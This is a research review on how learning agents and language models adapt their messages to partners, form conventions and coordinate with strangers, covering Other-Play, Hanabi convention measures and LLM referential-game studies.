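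Two kinds of speaker in the experiment worked out which attributes to avoid within about 20 practice games. One mostly used the attribute it expected to work best and occasionally tried another at random. The other had a separate policy for choosing probes, which was rewarded for the accuracy of the listener model afterwards. Both were at least five times faster than a speaker that chose its practice attributes at random.

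The two performed almost identically, so the reward for probing brought no visible advantage. A likely reason is that the speaker can only win this game by using attributes, and using one already shows whether the listener understands it. In the town with two tastes, by contrast, asking about the Station Café earns no reward by itself.

To test whether the embeddings recorded more than a list of past successes, Corona and colleagues sorted about 50,000 of them into 25 groups by similarity. These groups matched the true clusters of listeners much better than random groups did. A smaller demonstration used photographs of birds and five clusters of listeners, each poor at understanding one kind of attribute. With colour-blind listeners, the speaker began by mentioning colours, such as "brown back", because these distinguish the birds best. By the tenth game it mentioned colour less often, and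 by the hundredth it almost always mentioned shapes or patterns.

All this assumes that speaker and listener see the same thing in a picture. When Corona and colleagues gave the speaker one image-recognition network and the listeners another, performance fell drastically, although it stayed better than choosing attributes at random. The speaker's memory holds only the attribute and the result, so if the two networks disagree about whether a wing is black, the listener may fail with an attribute it understands, and the speaker will wrongly record that the listener doesn't understand it.

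### Predicting what each listener will choose

Zhu, Neubig and Bisk (2021), in *Few-shot Language Coordination by Modeling Theory of Mind*, built a speaker that, unlike the previous two, learns from the listener's actual choice, which is more informative than success or failure when there are many options. In their referential game, the listener reads a caption and picks one of ten similar photographs. Each listener knows 5,000 words, divided at random among ten languages, so it may know German well and Greek hardly at all. Zhu and colleagues made 120 listeners and used 80 for training, 20 for tuning the method and 20 for the final test.

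For each photograph the speaker writes 50 captions, five in every language. A listener model then predicts how likely this particular listener is to pick the right photograph after each caption, and the speaker sends the most promising one. The difficulty is to make such predictions after a handful of games. Zhu and colleagues used model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which trains the starting point of a network. The model begins with weights θ and adjusts them to the exchanges *D* that it has seen with this listener:

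θ′ = θ − η × ∇L(*D*; θ).

Here L measures how badly the model predicted the listener's choices, ∇L shows how each weight affects that error, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The model makes five adjustments and then predicts the listener's next choice. Training changes θ so that the predictions are good after the adjustments, not before them. This model's weights do change during testing, so they serve as the speaker's memory of the listener.

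In sessions of 20 games with new listeners, the success rates were:

| Speaker | Success |
|---|---|
| Sends the caption it finds most natural | 37.4% |
| Chooses with a model of one fixed listener (RSA) | 42.8% |
| Chooses with a model that adapts to this listener | 58.2% |
| Chooses with an exact copy of this listener | 91.2% |

The RSA speaker reasoned about the listener it had trained with, whatever languages the new listener knew, and this reasoning added only 5 points. The adaptive model added 21 points, about two fifths of what a perfect model would have added. Its predictions became more accurate during a session, so it was learning about the individual listener. The average includes the early games, when the speaker knew almost nothing about the listener.

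Zhu and colleagues also tried household tasks, such as cooling a bottle of wine and putting it on the table. The speaker could give instructions at four levels of detail, from the whole task to a single movement, and the 50 listeners had trained on different mixtures of the four. If the speaker says "cool the bottle" and the listener walks to the microwave, the speaker can infer that this listener doesn't know "cool" and say "walk to the fridge" instead. When the penalty for long instructions was small or zero, the adaptive speaker completed more tasks with fewer words than speakers that chose the level at random. When the penalty was large, it kept to short instructions for the whole task and had no significant advantage. This is weaker evidence than the referential game, because Zhu and colleagues did not compare the speaker with one that assumed a fixed listener.

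The benefit of a listener model is much smaller when there is only one listener. In Liu, Zhu and colleagues' *Computational Language Acquisition with Theory of Mind* (2023), a speaker learned English from a single fluent teacher while training an internal model of that teacher. When the wrong pictures were similar to the target, the teacher picked the right one 88 per cent of the time if the speaker relied heavily on the model, and 81 per cent if it had none. Replacing the learned model with an exact copy of the teacher did no better (87 per cent). With a single teacher, the speaker has no listener types to tell apart and can do all its training with the same listener.

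A speaker may also know a listener's type from the start, as an adult does when talking to a small child. Takmaz and colleagues (2023) studied this case in *Speaking the Language of Your Listener*. They trained each listener on photographs and descriptions from one of five subjects (appliances, food, indoor scenes, outdoor scenes or vehicles) and the speaker on all five. For each type of listener, the speaker had a simulator, a network trained to predict which of six photographs that listener would pick. When the simulator predicted that the speaker's draft description would lead to a wrong choice, the speaker adjusted its hidden state toward a correct prediction and wrote a new draft.

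| Speaker | Listener knows the subject | Listener doesn't know it |
|---|---|---|
| No simulator | 52.3% | 19.1% |
| Simulator of a listener who knows every subject | 65.1% | 19.1% |
| Simulator of this type of listener | 71.8% | 26.7% |

A speaker that considers how a well-informed listener would react gives clearer descriptions, but this doesn't help a listener who lacks the vocabulary. Knowing the listener's type does help, though only partly when the listener knows too few of the relevant words. The speaker found some ingenious ways around the gaps, such as describing a pink food truck as "pink donuts" to a listener who knew only food. Still, nearly three in four descriptions of unfamiliar subjects failed, though guessing would have succeeded only 16.7 per cent of the time. Many adapted descriptions were barely English, such as "must bookshelves in the salad?"

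### One code for everybody, or one for each

Training with many partners can also teach a speaker to use messages that most of them understand. This is the best it can do if it has no memory of its current partner, or too few exchanges to use that memory. *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context* (2026) cites evidence that people also settle on wording that suits their partners in general when adapting to each one brings no advantage.

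Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou (2021), in *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language*, suspected that a fixed population would gradually lose its variety as its members adapted to each other, so they let the population grow. A central listener trains with all the speakers collected so far. The newest speaker then trains with that listener, trains on some human captions so that it keeps to English, and joins the collection. A central speaker learns from a growing collection of listeners in the same way. The researchers used MAML here too, and gave the agents 5,000 human captions in all.

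As the collection grew, its members differed more in how well the central listener understood them, which Gupta and colleagues take as a sign of growing diversity. They then ran the procedure five times and paired speakers and listeners from different runs, and success hardly fell. Agents trained with an earlier method that used a fixed population did well with their own partners but much less reliably with partners from other runs. The central agents also did better than the alternatives in games with people, both as speakers and as listeners.

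People never played two games in a row with the same agent, so neither side had much chance to adapt. The result is therefore evidence that the code is widely understood, but not that the agent can work out an individual's habits. The human captions probably explain part of the success, since they gave all five runs the same language to stay close to.

In *Drawing with Strangers* (Kim, 2026), agents had no shared language and communicated by drawing a few strokes. The listener had to find, among ten pictures, one of the same kind as the speaker's. Kim trained 16 separate groups and then paired agents from different groups. With handwritten digits as the pictures, these pairs succeeded in 23 per cent of exchanges when each group was a single agent that had practised with itself, and in 90 per cent when each group had 256 agents. Pairs from the same group succeeded in 95 per cent. With small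 photographs, success between groups rose from 16 to 46 per cent as groups grew from 1 to 64 agents, compared with 60 per cent within groups.

Larger groups drew sketches that looked more like the pictures, which gave separate groups something in common. This was possible because a drawing, unlike an arbitrary symbol, can resemble its subject.

Kim also trained a single speaker with many listeners, which is closer to the other experiments described here. Success between groups improved much more slowly than when every agent both drew and interpreted with many partners. Kim suggests that the listeners adapt to the single speaker's quirks. In the studies by Charakorn, Corona and Zhu and their colleagues, the partners had finished learning before they were paired with the speaker, so they could not adapt to it.

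### What the populations leave out

The five studies that train for varied partners differ in what they hide from the speaker and in how much it gets to see:

| Study | Hidden from the trained agent | Feedback about the partner | How the partners differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charakorn and colleagues | Which of 120 codes the partner uses | Success or failure | Hand-coded one-to-one codes |
| Corona and colleagues | Which attributes the listener understands | Success or failure | 25 clusters with different gaps in understanding |
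| Zhu and colleagues | Which languages or instructions the listener knows | The listener's choice | Networks trained on different texts |
| Takmaz and colleagues | Nothing, since the speaker knows the type | None during the game | Networks trained on different subjects |
| Gupta and colleagues | How the partner uses English | Success or failure, plus human captions | Agents from successive stages of training |

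Scores cannot be compared across studies because the games offer between two and fifteen options and the partners vary much more in some studies than in others. Some comparisons within a study generalize better. More varied training partners helped in both studies that tested this directly, one by Charakorn and colleagues and the other by Gupta and colleagues. Adapting to the individual listener helped most where a wrong assumption about them did the most harm, as with Zhu's multilingual listeners.

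The listeners in all these games differ in code or knowledge, but never in preferences. A speaker trained with them will therefore mistake differences in preference for differences in code, as the two-level model of conventions does.

Suppose nine in ten locals in the training town use the restaurants' names correctly and one in ten swaps them. All of them like hot food, and each misspeaks one time in ten. The asker then meets a local who likes cold food, which none of the locals in training did. It asks which restaurant is better, follows the advice and gets a cold dinner. The probability it gives to swapped names rises from 10 to 50 per cent, and after a second cold dinner it is 90. The asker now reverses everything this local says, which works for choosing dinner but not for finding out which restaurant opens on Sundays.

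Training must include both locals who like cold food and tasks in which the difference between taste and code affects the reward, such as the question about Sundays. Without such tasks, the asker gets no reward for keeping taste and code apart in its memory.

### Work since 2025

Later experiments support the idea that agents model their partners only when doing so affects the reward. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent agents solely to get soups served in a cooking game, with partners who were fast at some jobs and slow at others. The agent could choose its partner's job, which works like a request that the partner always obeys. After training, a simple classifier could predict the partner's speeds from the agent's hidden state, even for new partners. The classifier did no better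 than chance at the start of an episode and improved as the agent saw more of its partner. When the agent couldn't choose its partner's job, its hidden state held much less information about the partner's speeds, although it had trained with the same varied population.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) examined agents whose interests conflict. The agents played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Half of an agent's opponents were other learners and half followed random fixed rules, and the agent was not told which kind it faced. The agents learned to work out an opponent's strategy during the game, and ended up cooperating with each other. When the researchers removed the fixed-rule opponents, or told the agents which kind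 they faced, the agents learned to defect.

The ability to adapt also made the agents exploitable. A new agent trained against a frozen copy of an adaptive one learned to steer it into cooperating on unfair terms. A speaker that infers its listener's type can be exploited in the same way, because a listener with other interests can imitate a type that the speaker treats well. The partners in the five earlier studies had no reason to do this. Weis and colleagues found that when both agents could exploit each other this way, their attempts pushed both towards cooperation. However, their game has no messages, and they have not shown that the same would happen with cheap talk.

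In *Learning to Communicate Across Modalities* (2026), agents that perceive the world differently, as Corona's speaker and listeners do, learn to communicate successfully, with some loss of efficiency and consistency. They develop the code together, so they do not have to guess how an unfamiliar partner perceives the world. *CooT* (2025) notes that most methods require a great deal of training to cover enough kinds of partner, and describes an agent that adapts to new partners from a few examples of their behaviour.

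Populations of listeners with different preferences have mainly been used to train assistants for people. The simulated users for CAPE, the questioning assistant described earlier, differ in the explanations they prefer. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) trains an assistant on 1,000 simulated people with different preferences, modelled on census data, and then adapts it to each user over several sessions. In a study with 34 participants, people more often preferred the personalized assistant's responses, and their satisfaction and trust rose as it adapted. The simulated people all share a language with the assistant, so this population lacks differences in code, while the earlier ones lacked differences in preferences.

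Designers set nearly all of these differences between listeners. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) raises this objection to an earlier study of listeners trained on different subjects. It notes that researchers lack evidence from sending the same request for help to people who have a piece of information and people who don't. Without such evidence, researchers cannot tell whether a speaker that copes with simulated gaps in knowledge would cope with real ones.

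## Talking to a listener for the first time

A speaker that has trained with many kinds of listener still needs a few exchanges to find out which kind it has met, and sometimes it gets only one. Suppose the local with the red and blue cards meets a visitor from another town, who will look at one card, choose a restaurant and never return. The two towns' codes match only by chance, so the visitor can do no better than guess. The local needs a message that any sensible visitor would understand the same way, such as pointing at the restaurant.

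### Strangers and teammates

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) named this problem zero-shot coordination in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Several designers each train an agent for the same cooperative game, and the agents then play together with no joint practice and no time to adjust. The designers may agree beforehand on a general training method, but not on how their agents should play a particular game. The question is which method they should all choose.

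In ad hoc teamwork, an older problem, an agent has to join partners who already have their own habits, like a robot joining an existing football team. Anwar, Pandian and colleagues (2024), in *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe this as learning the best response to a population of partners, which is what the speakers that trained with multilingual or colour-blind listeners were learning to do. In zero-shot coordination, the designer has no such population to train the agent with, but the partner is more predictable because its designer has also prepared it to meet strangers.

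### The lever that pays less

Hu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, both score 1, and otherwise they score nothing. The levers are alike, so the strangers can only choose at random, and they match one time in ten. In a second version, a match on one of the levers scores 0.9 instead of 1. Strangers who each pick at random from the other nine match one time in nine and average 0.11, while strangers who both pull the 0.9 lever score 0.9 every time. That lever would be the better choice even if a match on it scored only 0.2. Self-play never leads to it, because two agents that practise together can settle on a lever that scores 1.

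Other-Play makes one change to self-play. In each training game, the agent plays with a copy of itself that sees the game under different labels. The relabelling shuffles whatever is interchangeable, which here means the nine levers that pay 1. An agent that always pulls the third lever finds its partner at each of the nine equally often, and scores 1/9 on average. An agent that always pulls the odd lever finds its partner there every time. In symbols, Other-Play looks for the policy π that maximizes

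the average, over all φ in Φ, of J(π¹, φ(π²)).

Here π¹ and π² are the policy's instructions for the two players, and J is their average return when they play together. Φ is the set of the game's symmetries, which are relabellings that leave the game unchanged, and φ is one of them. Ordinary self-play maximizes J(π¹, π²). Hu and colleagues prove that if one designer uses Other-Play, the other can do no better than to use it too.

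If showing a card carries no penalty and the hot food is equally likely to be on either side, swapping red and blue leaves the card game unchanged. Half the relabelled visitors then read the local's code backwards, so every code averages ½. Other-Play cannot create a shared code here, and only teaches agents not to rely on one.

The designers have to supply Φ and agree on what the game is. If one designer believes that the fourth lever gives a reward of 0.9 and another believes it is the seventh, their agents will never choose the same lever, even though both follow Other-Play correctly. Anwar and colleagues point out that the standard problem assumes every agent knows the game exactly and knows that the others do. They drop this assumption by treating the true game as hidden and each agent's version of it as a private clue. Agents trained across many such games learned to coordinate with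 strangers whose versions differed.

Two designers who both use Other-Play will still write different programs. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play the cooperative card game Yokai, using 11 implementations of Other-Play that differed in details such as the type of network. Agents from different implementations averaged 4.85 points together, close to the 4.89 for agents from the same implementation. This is reassuring, but it covers one game, and the researchers had already discarded another 11 implementations whose agents played badly even with their own partners.

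The main test of Other-Play was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Players build a stack from 1 to 5 in each of five colours. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a token on a hint, which names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. Three misplayed cards end the game, and the top score is 25. Hu and colleagues shuffled the colours, which are interchangeable, but not the numbers, because players have to build the stacks in order. They also tried an extra training task in which agents predict whether each of their own cards is playable.

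| Training | Score with own partner | Score with a separately trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play with the extra task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

In one failed pairing of self-play agents, the speaker hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", but the listener took it to mean "play your second card". Other-Play removes private codes that depend on a particular colour, but it doesn't remove all private codes. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and shuffling the colours doesn't change that rule.

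Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, to play one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent.

### When cost and frequency choose the code

If messages differ in cost and intents differ in frequency, strangers can work out the same code. Suppose the hot food is on the left 70 per cent of the time. The red card lies within the local's reach, so showing it costs 1, while the blue card is in a drawer and costs 2. If red means left, the average cost is

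0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3.

If red means right, the average cost is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7. The local prefers the first code, and a visitor who knows the odds and the costs can work this out without having met the local.

The saving is (0.7 − 0.3) × (2 − 1) = 0.4, the difference in frequency times the difference in cost. If either difference is 0, there is no saving and the two codes are interchangeable again. The local also has to care enough about the visitor's dinner to open the drawer, because always showing red costs only 1 and is right 70 per cent of the time. Using both cards is better only if a hot dinner is worth more than 1 to the local.

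*Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (Bullard, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a simulated robot that could communicate only by moving. The listener saw through a camera where the robot stopped and had to guess which of five intents the robot had. Longer moves used more energy, and the most common intent came up 44 per cent of the time.

In the harder version, the robot had 17 moves. One had the lowest cost, and the other 16 formed four groups of four, with equal costs within each group. After self-play training, listeners gave the right intent an average probability of 95 per cent with their training partners but 24 per cent with strangers, which is worse than always guessing the most common intent. Each pair had developed its own way of assigning different intents to moves of equal cost, so a stranger can learn about the intent only from the group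 a move belongs to.

Other-Play reached 93 per cent with strangers when Bullard and colleagues specified which moves were interchangeable. Their own method, QED, also reached 93 per cent, but it discovers the interchangeable moves during training. It trains several pairs, looks for relabellings that turn one pair's code into another's, and then trains new pairs by Other-Play with those relabellings. It repeats this until pairs do as well with strangers as with their own partners. QED's result fell to 20 per cent, which is chance, when the intents were equally common, and to 27 per cent when moves were free.

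Agents may also fail to find the best code. An easier version with ten moves, each with its own cost, had only one best code, but self-play pairs still averaged 42 per cent with strangers because some had settled on a worse one. When the researchers kept only the best-performing pairs, the average rose to 96 per cent. QED has the same weakness, and Bullard and colleagues warn that it can learn false symmetries from imperfect pairs.

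### What conventions add in Hanabi

Experienced Hanabi players teach each other a code, so no calculation of this kind would produce it. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) measures how much the code conveys by comparing how often players' cards failed with how often they would be expected to fail if hints had only their literal meaning.

Suppose the hints show that a card is red or blue and numbered 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 will fit. Given the cards the player can see, this card could be any of eight remaining cards, three of which fit, so the literal probability of failure is 5/8. The convention gap is the average of this probability over many plays, minus the actual failure rate.

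In 425 games between people on a public website, the gap was 26.2 percentage points, compared with 16.4 for people who played with computer programs and −0.6 for pairs of rule-based programs. Caution alone does not explain people's choices, because the card that looked safest on a literal reading would have failed 15.6 per cent of the time, while the card they played failed 5.3 per cent of the time. The gap also depended on how the partner chose hints. It was 24.1 points for people who played with a program that reasoned about the intent behind hints, and 6.2 with one that didn't. A positive gap does not prove that the players shared a convention, since a partner who tends to hint at playable cards also produces one.

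*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) uses the same measure to identify which conventions people and trained agents use. The agents were trained with off-belief learning, a 2021 method with several levels. At level 1, an agent interprets its partner's past actions as if the partner had chosen them at random, so it learns nothing from a hint beyond its literal content. An agent at each higher level interprets them as if an agent one level below had chosen them. The gap rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5.

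Three quarters of the level 5 gap came from one convention, that a colour hint means "play this card now". If the hints carried only their literal meaning, these plays should have failed 41 per cent of the time, but they failed 0.8 per cent of the time. People did about as well with colour hints. People and agents differed most in their use of the finesse, in which a player hints at one card to get the partner to play another. In 193 cases, a person played a card that no hint had pointed to, straight after a colour hint about another card. On the literal meaning alone, 69.6 per cent of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7 per cent did. Level 5 agents almost never tried this, yet they scored more than the people (24.16 against 18.52), so the gap does not measure skill.

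Fukushima and Puphal then measured how much the agents' conventions contributed to their score. When a level 5 agent was about to play a card in a chosen situation, they made it take its next best move instead. Any interruption would lower the score somewhat, so for comparison they also blocked plays at random, equally often. Blocking plays in the most important situation lowered the score by 0.39 points, compared with 0.27 for random blocking. Blocking the eight most important situations one at a time lowered it by 0.77 points in total, and blocking all eight at once lowered it by 1.84.

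The agents partly worked around each block when it was applied alone. When the researchers stopped them from responding immediately to colour hints, the agents often played the same cards a turn later. The losses in score are upper bounds, because the agents could not retrain. These losses don't measure the value of the finesse, which the agents used too rarely for the researchers to block.

### Strategies written as programs

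The best results with unfamiliar partners on several benchmarks now come from language models that write their strategy as a program. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave each model the rules of a game, two hours, and tools for writing and testing code. Each model was asked to write a program that would play well with others written independently. It could test its program with a copy of itself, but it had no internet access and never saw the other programs. The researchers ran each model six times, with differently worded instructions, then paired the finished programs, which played without further help from the models.

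In six kitchens from the cooking game Overcooked V2, programs from separate runs of GPT-6 Astra averaged 137 to 211 points when playing together, depending on the kitchen. The best of four earlier training methods averaged 6 to 112, and Other-Play scored below zero in three of the six kitchens. In a version of Yokai where players could forget cards, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 6.9 with each other. Other-Play scored 0, and pairs of people had averaged 5.7 in 25 games.

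The models' notes help explain this. Fable 5.1 wrote alternative partners to test whether its strategy depended on its own habits. Some programs signalled the convention they would use, detected when the partner departed from it, and switched. The models' goal also mattered. When Chirra and colleagues asked the models to maximize their score with themselves, the more capable ones had a larger gap between that score and their score with strangers.

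In Hanabi, the programs also had to play with outsiders: Will-Hanabi, a bot that follows conventions published by human players, and a group of bots that had learned from records of human games. Some models received a plain-language description of the published conventions. A hybrid method trained a neural network by self-play, with an extra penalty for departing from the program's moves.

| Player | With itself | With a separate run | With bots trained on human games | With Will-Hanabi |
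|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Fable 5.1, rules only | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Fable 5.1 with the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid, using Fable 5.1's program | 24.31 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

Will-Hanabi scores 21.05 with a copy of itself, so the description of the conventions made Fable 5.1 almost as good a partner as that copy. The hybrid was slightly better.

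The models may have learned something about these games from their training texts. When Chirra and colleagues tested them on the Hanabi conventions, they earned 83 to 89 per cent of the points for recall and 42 to 75 per cent on worked examples. This knowledge probably helps to explain their score of 14.87 without instructions. Memory is less likely to explain the Overcooked results, since GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens and the programs also did well in two new kitchens. No people played in these tests.

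Slightly older models had done badly in much simpler games. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, used a game in which the first player sees a cat or a dog behind a wall and the second has to guess which. A right guess earns the pair 10 and a wrong one loses 10. The first player can turn on a light for free, or remove the wall for 5, which guarantees a total of 5. If *p* is the chance that both read the light the same way, turning on the light earns 20*p* − 10 on average, which beats removing the wall only if *p* is above 75 per cent.

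Gemini 3 Pro, as first player, noted that the choice was arbitrary and turned the light on to signal a cat. GPT-5.2, as second player, took "on" to mean a dog and called this the natural convention. Words can also suggest a rule for choosing that competes with the payoffs. In another game, players could match on either the lever with a slightly higher payoff or the one with a big red arrow, and different models preferred different levers.

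These results conflict less with the later ones than they seem to. The earlier models gave their answers without testing them, and Chirra and colleagues found that repeated testing was essential for consistently good results with strangers. Greater capability alone doesn't seem to be enough. According to Hayler and colleagues, more reasoning led Claude Opus 5 to remove the wall more often, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

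### Avoiding conventions or learning them

Other-Play and the first level of off-belief learning avoid arbitrary conventions. Hayler and colleagues got a similar effect by briefly instructing each model in its prompt not to use a signal that an equivalent one could replace. The models then consistently removed the wall. But they also kept choosing the safe option in other games, where they could have formed a convention during play.

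Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, argue that avoiding conventions is unrealistic with people, who often settle on habits shaped by their own history. The evidence varies with the people involved. Other-Play improved scores with members of a board game club, who had no reason to expect an elaborate code. Level 4 of off-belief learning scored only 5.19 with Will-Hanabi, whose conventions are taught by a community.

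Avoiding conventions also loses more reward the longer two agents play together. In the game with the wall, removing it earns 5 every round. Suppose the second player always guesses and is equally likely to have either of the two codes. If the first player signals instead, it averages 0 in the first round but then knows the code and earns 10 in every later round. Signalling therefore earns more in total over three or more rounds. But if the second player also changes its code after a failure, both switch and fail again.

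ConventionPlay trains an agent for partners that may or may not be able to change. It first trains partners that each follow one convention, and groups them by how well they play together. It then trains adaptable partners, each of which can follow some conventions but not all. The final agent trains with both kinds, so it has to find out whether its partner can follow a better convention than the current one.

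In a 20-round matching game where some conventions earned higher rewards than others, this agent kept trying for a better convention for three to six rounds before giving in to a partner who could not change. Most other agents gave in after one to three. Sriraman and colleagues report gains of 10 to 50 per cent with adaptable partners and losses of up to 5 per cent with fixed ones, although the loss was 7 points on a 100-point scale in one version of a manufacturing task. In that task, agents trained by other methods often got stuck because each waited for the other to commit to a plan. Their method assumes that a stranger is equally likely to follow any of the conventions it found in training, and the tests involved only a few conventions.

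Relabelling can also widen the range of conventions an agent learns to follow. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Hammond, Craggs and colleagues, 2024) relabels the games that an agent plays with its training partners. For example, training with a driver who stops at red then also provides practice with drivers who stop at green. This raised Hanabi scores with unfamiliar partners by up to 17 per cent. Other-Play uses the same relabelling to stop an agent from relying on any of these conventions.

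An agent could also learn a community's code by watching its members talk, but it would see the message and the response, not what the speaker intended. Cope and McBurney (2023), in *Joining the Conversation*, give the example of a shopper who follows a confusing note around a supermarket. They propose that the observer look for the route that best combines a high reward with closeness to the shopper's route, and treat it as the one the writer meant. They have not tested the idea.

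Being told the convention saves all this work, but the description has to fit the listener. The text that raised Fable 5.1's score with Will-Hanabi lowered its score with the bots trained on human games from 19.34 to 18.17. A visitor who reads in a guidebook that red means left can use a local's card on the first evening. But if the guidebook describes the next town, where red means right, the visitor gets a cold dinner every night, whereas ignoring the cards would give a hot dinner half the time.

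## Language models and their partners' conventions

A language model already knows a human language before its first conversation, so it doesn't have to work out with its partner what a red or a blue card means. But it may still fail to adapt that language to each partner. Suppose a local calls the restaurant with hot food "the one with the crooked chimney" on the first evening, "the crooked chimney" on the second and "Crooked" after that. An asker that adapts will start saying "Crooked" to this local and go back to the long description with the next local.

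### Figures that have no names

Most tests of whether language models form conventions with their partners use repeated referential games, which were also used to study how people settle on names for tangrams, abstract figures in which one person may see a skater and another a dancer. The speaker describes one of about ten figures, the listener tries to pick it out, and each figure is the target several times. Researchers look for the same signs of a convention as in human pairs: the listener is right more often, the descriptions get shorter, and the partners reuse the same words.

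Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, ran the game with 109 students and with GPT-5, used in October 2025 at a low reasoning setting. Each pair saw ten tangrams, and each figure was the target once in each of five blocks. Partners swapped roles every round, and afterwards both learned the target and the listener's choice. Some students played with another student and some with GPT-5, without knowing which, and GPT-5 also played with copies of itself.

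| Pair | Correct choices, first block | Correct choices, last block | Words per message, last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 |

The human pairs started with about 20 words per message. The GPT-5 pairs started with 58 and hardly shortened their messages, but they made almost no mistakes from the fourth block on. The mixed pairs started as badly as the GPT-5 pairs and improved slowly.

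People and GPT-5 also described the figures differently. Jones and colleagues had another model sort the descriptions, and it classed 68 per cent of those in human pairs as analogies, such as "the ice skater", but only 5 per cent of those in GPT-5 pairs. GPT-5 mostly listed shapes and angles, sometimes with an analogy added. In mixed pairs, people often proposed a short name that GPT-5 didn't adopt. Speakers generally stayed closer to their pair's last description of a figure if it had worked, but GPT-5 didn't when speaking to a person.

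These differences might be stylistic, so Jones and colleagues ran a second experiment, instructing GPT-5 to use analogies, write very short descriptions and shorten them further during the game. The messages in mixed pairs were now as short as those in human pairs, and 59 per cent of participants thought GPT-5 was a person, up from 12 per cent under the original instructions. Accuracy rose slightly but stayed well below that of human pairs, and so did the overlap in wording. Pairs of GPT-5 copies with the same instructions wrote short messages and were still highly accurate.

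Long messages therefore don't explain why the mixed pairs did badly. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need similar ways of seeing the figures before they can build on each other's names for them. In the terms used for agents that invent their own codes, pairing two copies of GPT-5 is close to self-play, while pairing a person with GPT-5 is cross-play, even though both speak English.

### Baskets, and models without time to think

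In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), even pairs of identical models did badly at a task in which a speaker described 12 baskets in a given order and a listener picked them out from a set of 16. The partners could exchange as many typed messages as they liked, and each kept the same role for four rounds. The model was GPT-5.2, with reasoning switched off so that it would answer at conversational speed.

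Accuracy rose from 80 per cent to over 90 for human pairs but fell from 92 to 77 for pairs of GPT-5.2 copies. When GPT-5.2 described baskets to a person, accuracy started at 85 per cent and dropped by about 15 points a round. When a person described them to GPT-5.2, accuracy started lowest of all and didn't improve, although these pairs used far more words than the others. GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, or added new details to a description that had already worked. As a listener, it tended to confirm each choice by repeating the whole description.

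The model pairs may have declined largely because they ran without reasoning. When Zeng and colleagues switched reasoning on, pairs of GPT-5.2 copies got 92 to 100 per cent right in the fourth round. The researchers still saw no sign of common ground, because accuracy didn't rise steadily from round to round, but these pairs started at 92 to 100 per cent and had little room to improve. The researchers also ran each of these settings at most twice, so a single basket could move a score by four points or more.

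In equally small trials, GPT-5.2 paired with Gemini 3 Pro fell to 50 per cent by the fourth round, and GPT-5.2 paired with Claude Opus 4.5 never got above 63 per cent. Pairs of different models had often done better than copies of the same model in negotiation, but there they talked about wood and stone, whose names both models already knew, while the baskets had no agreed names.

Other work with models from 2024 and 2025 gave similar results. *TRACE* summarizes a study by Zhao and Conwell (2025), in which human pairs improved from 78 to 96 per cent over six rounds with tangrams. Pairs of GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash formed no comparable conventions.

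### Comparing partners with pairs that never met

The GPT-5 pairs in Jones and colleagues' first experiment reused about twice as much of their earlier wording as the human pairs did. Partners can use the same words without having agreed on them, so this reuse is not necessarily a sign of strong agreement. Suppose 80 per cent of the people in a town would call a restaurant "the chimney place" unprompted. Two locals who have never spoken to each other will then both use that name 64 per cent of the time. If two friends also match 64 per cent of the time, their conversations have not made them more likely to match. The problem is worse with two copies of one model, because both choose their words from the same probabilities.

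*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* measures what the conversations add for GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting by comparing real pairs with artificial ones. In the study, 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents played 905 rounds with boards of 20 coloured tangram pieces, and 42 recorded human pairs had played 3,288 rounds of the same game. A program assembled the artificial pairs, or pseudo-pairs, by taking a round from one real pair and looking for a matching round in another.

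The rounds had to match in four ways, and each removes a different reason for two strangers to sound more or less alike than partners do:

- The target had to be the same, since people describing the same thing share words anyway.
- The rounds had to come from about the same point in the game, never more than two rounds apart, because descriptions change with practice.
- The number of turns had to be similar as far as possible, because a longer exchange offers more chances to repeat a word.
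- The outcome had to be the same where possible, because failed rounds tend to run longer.

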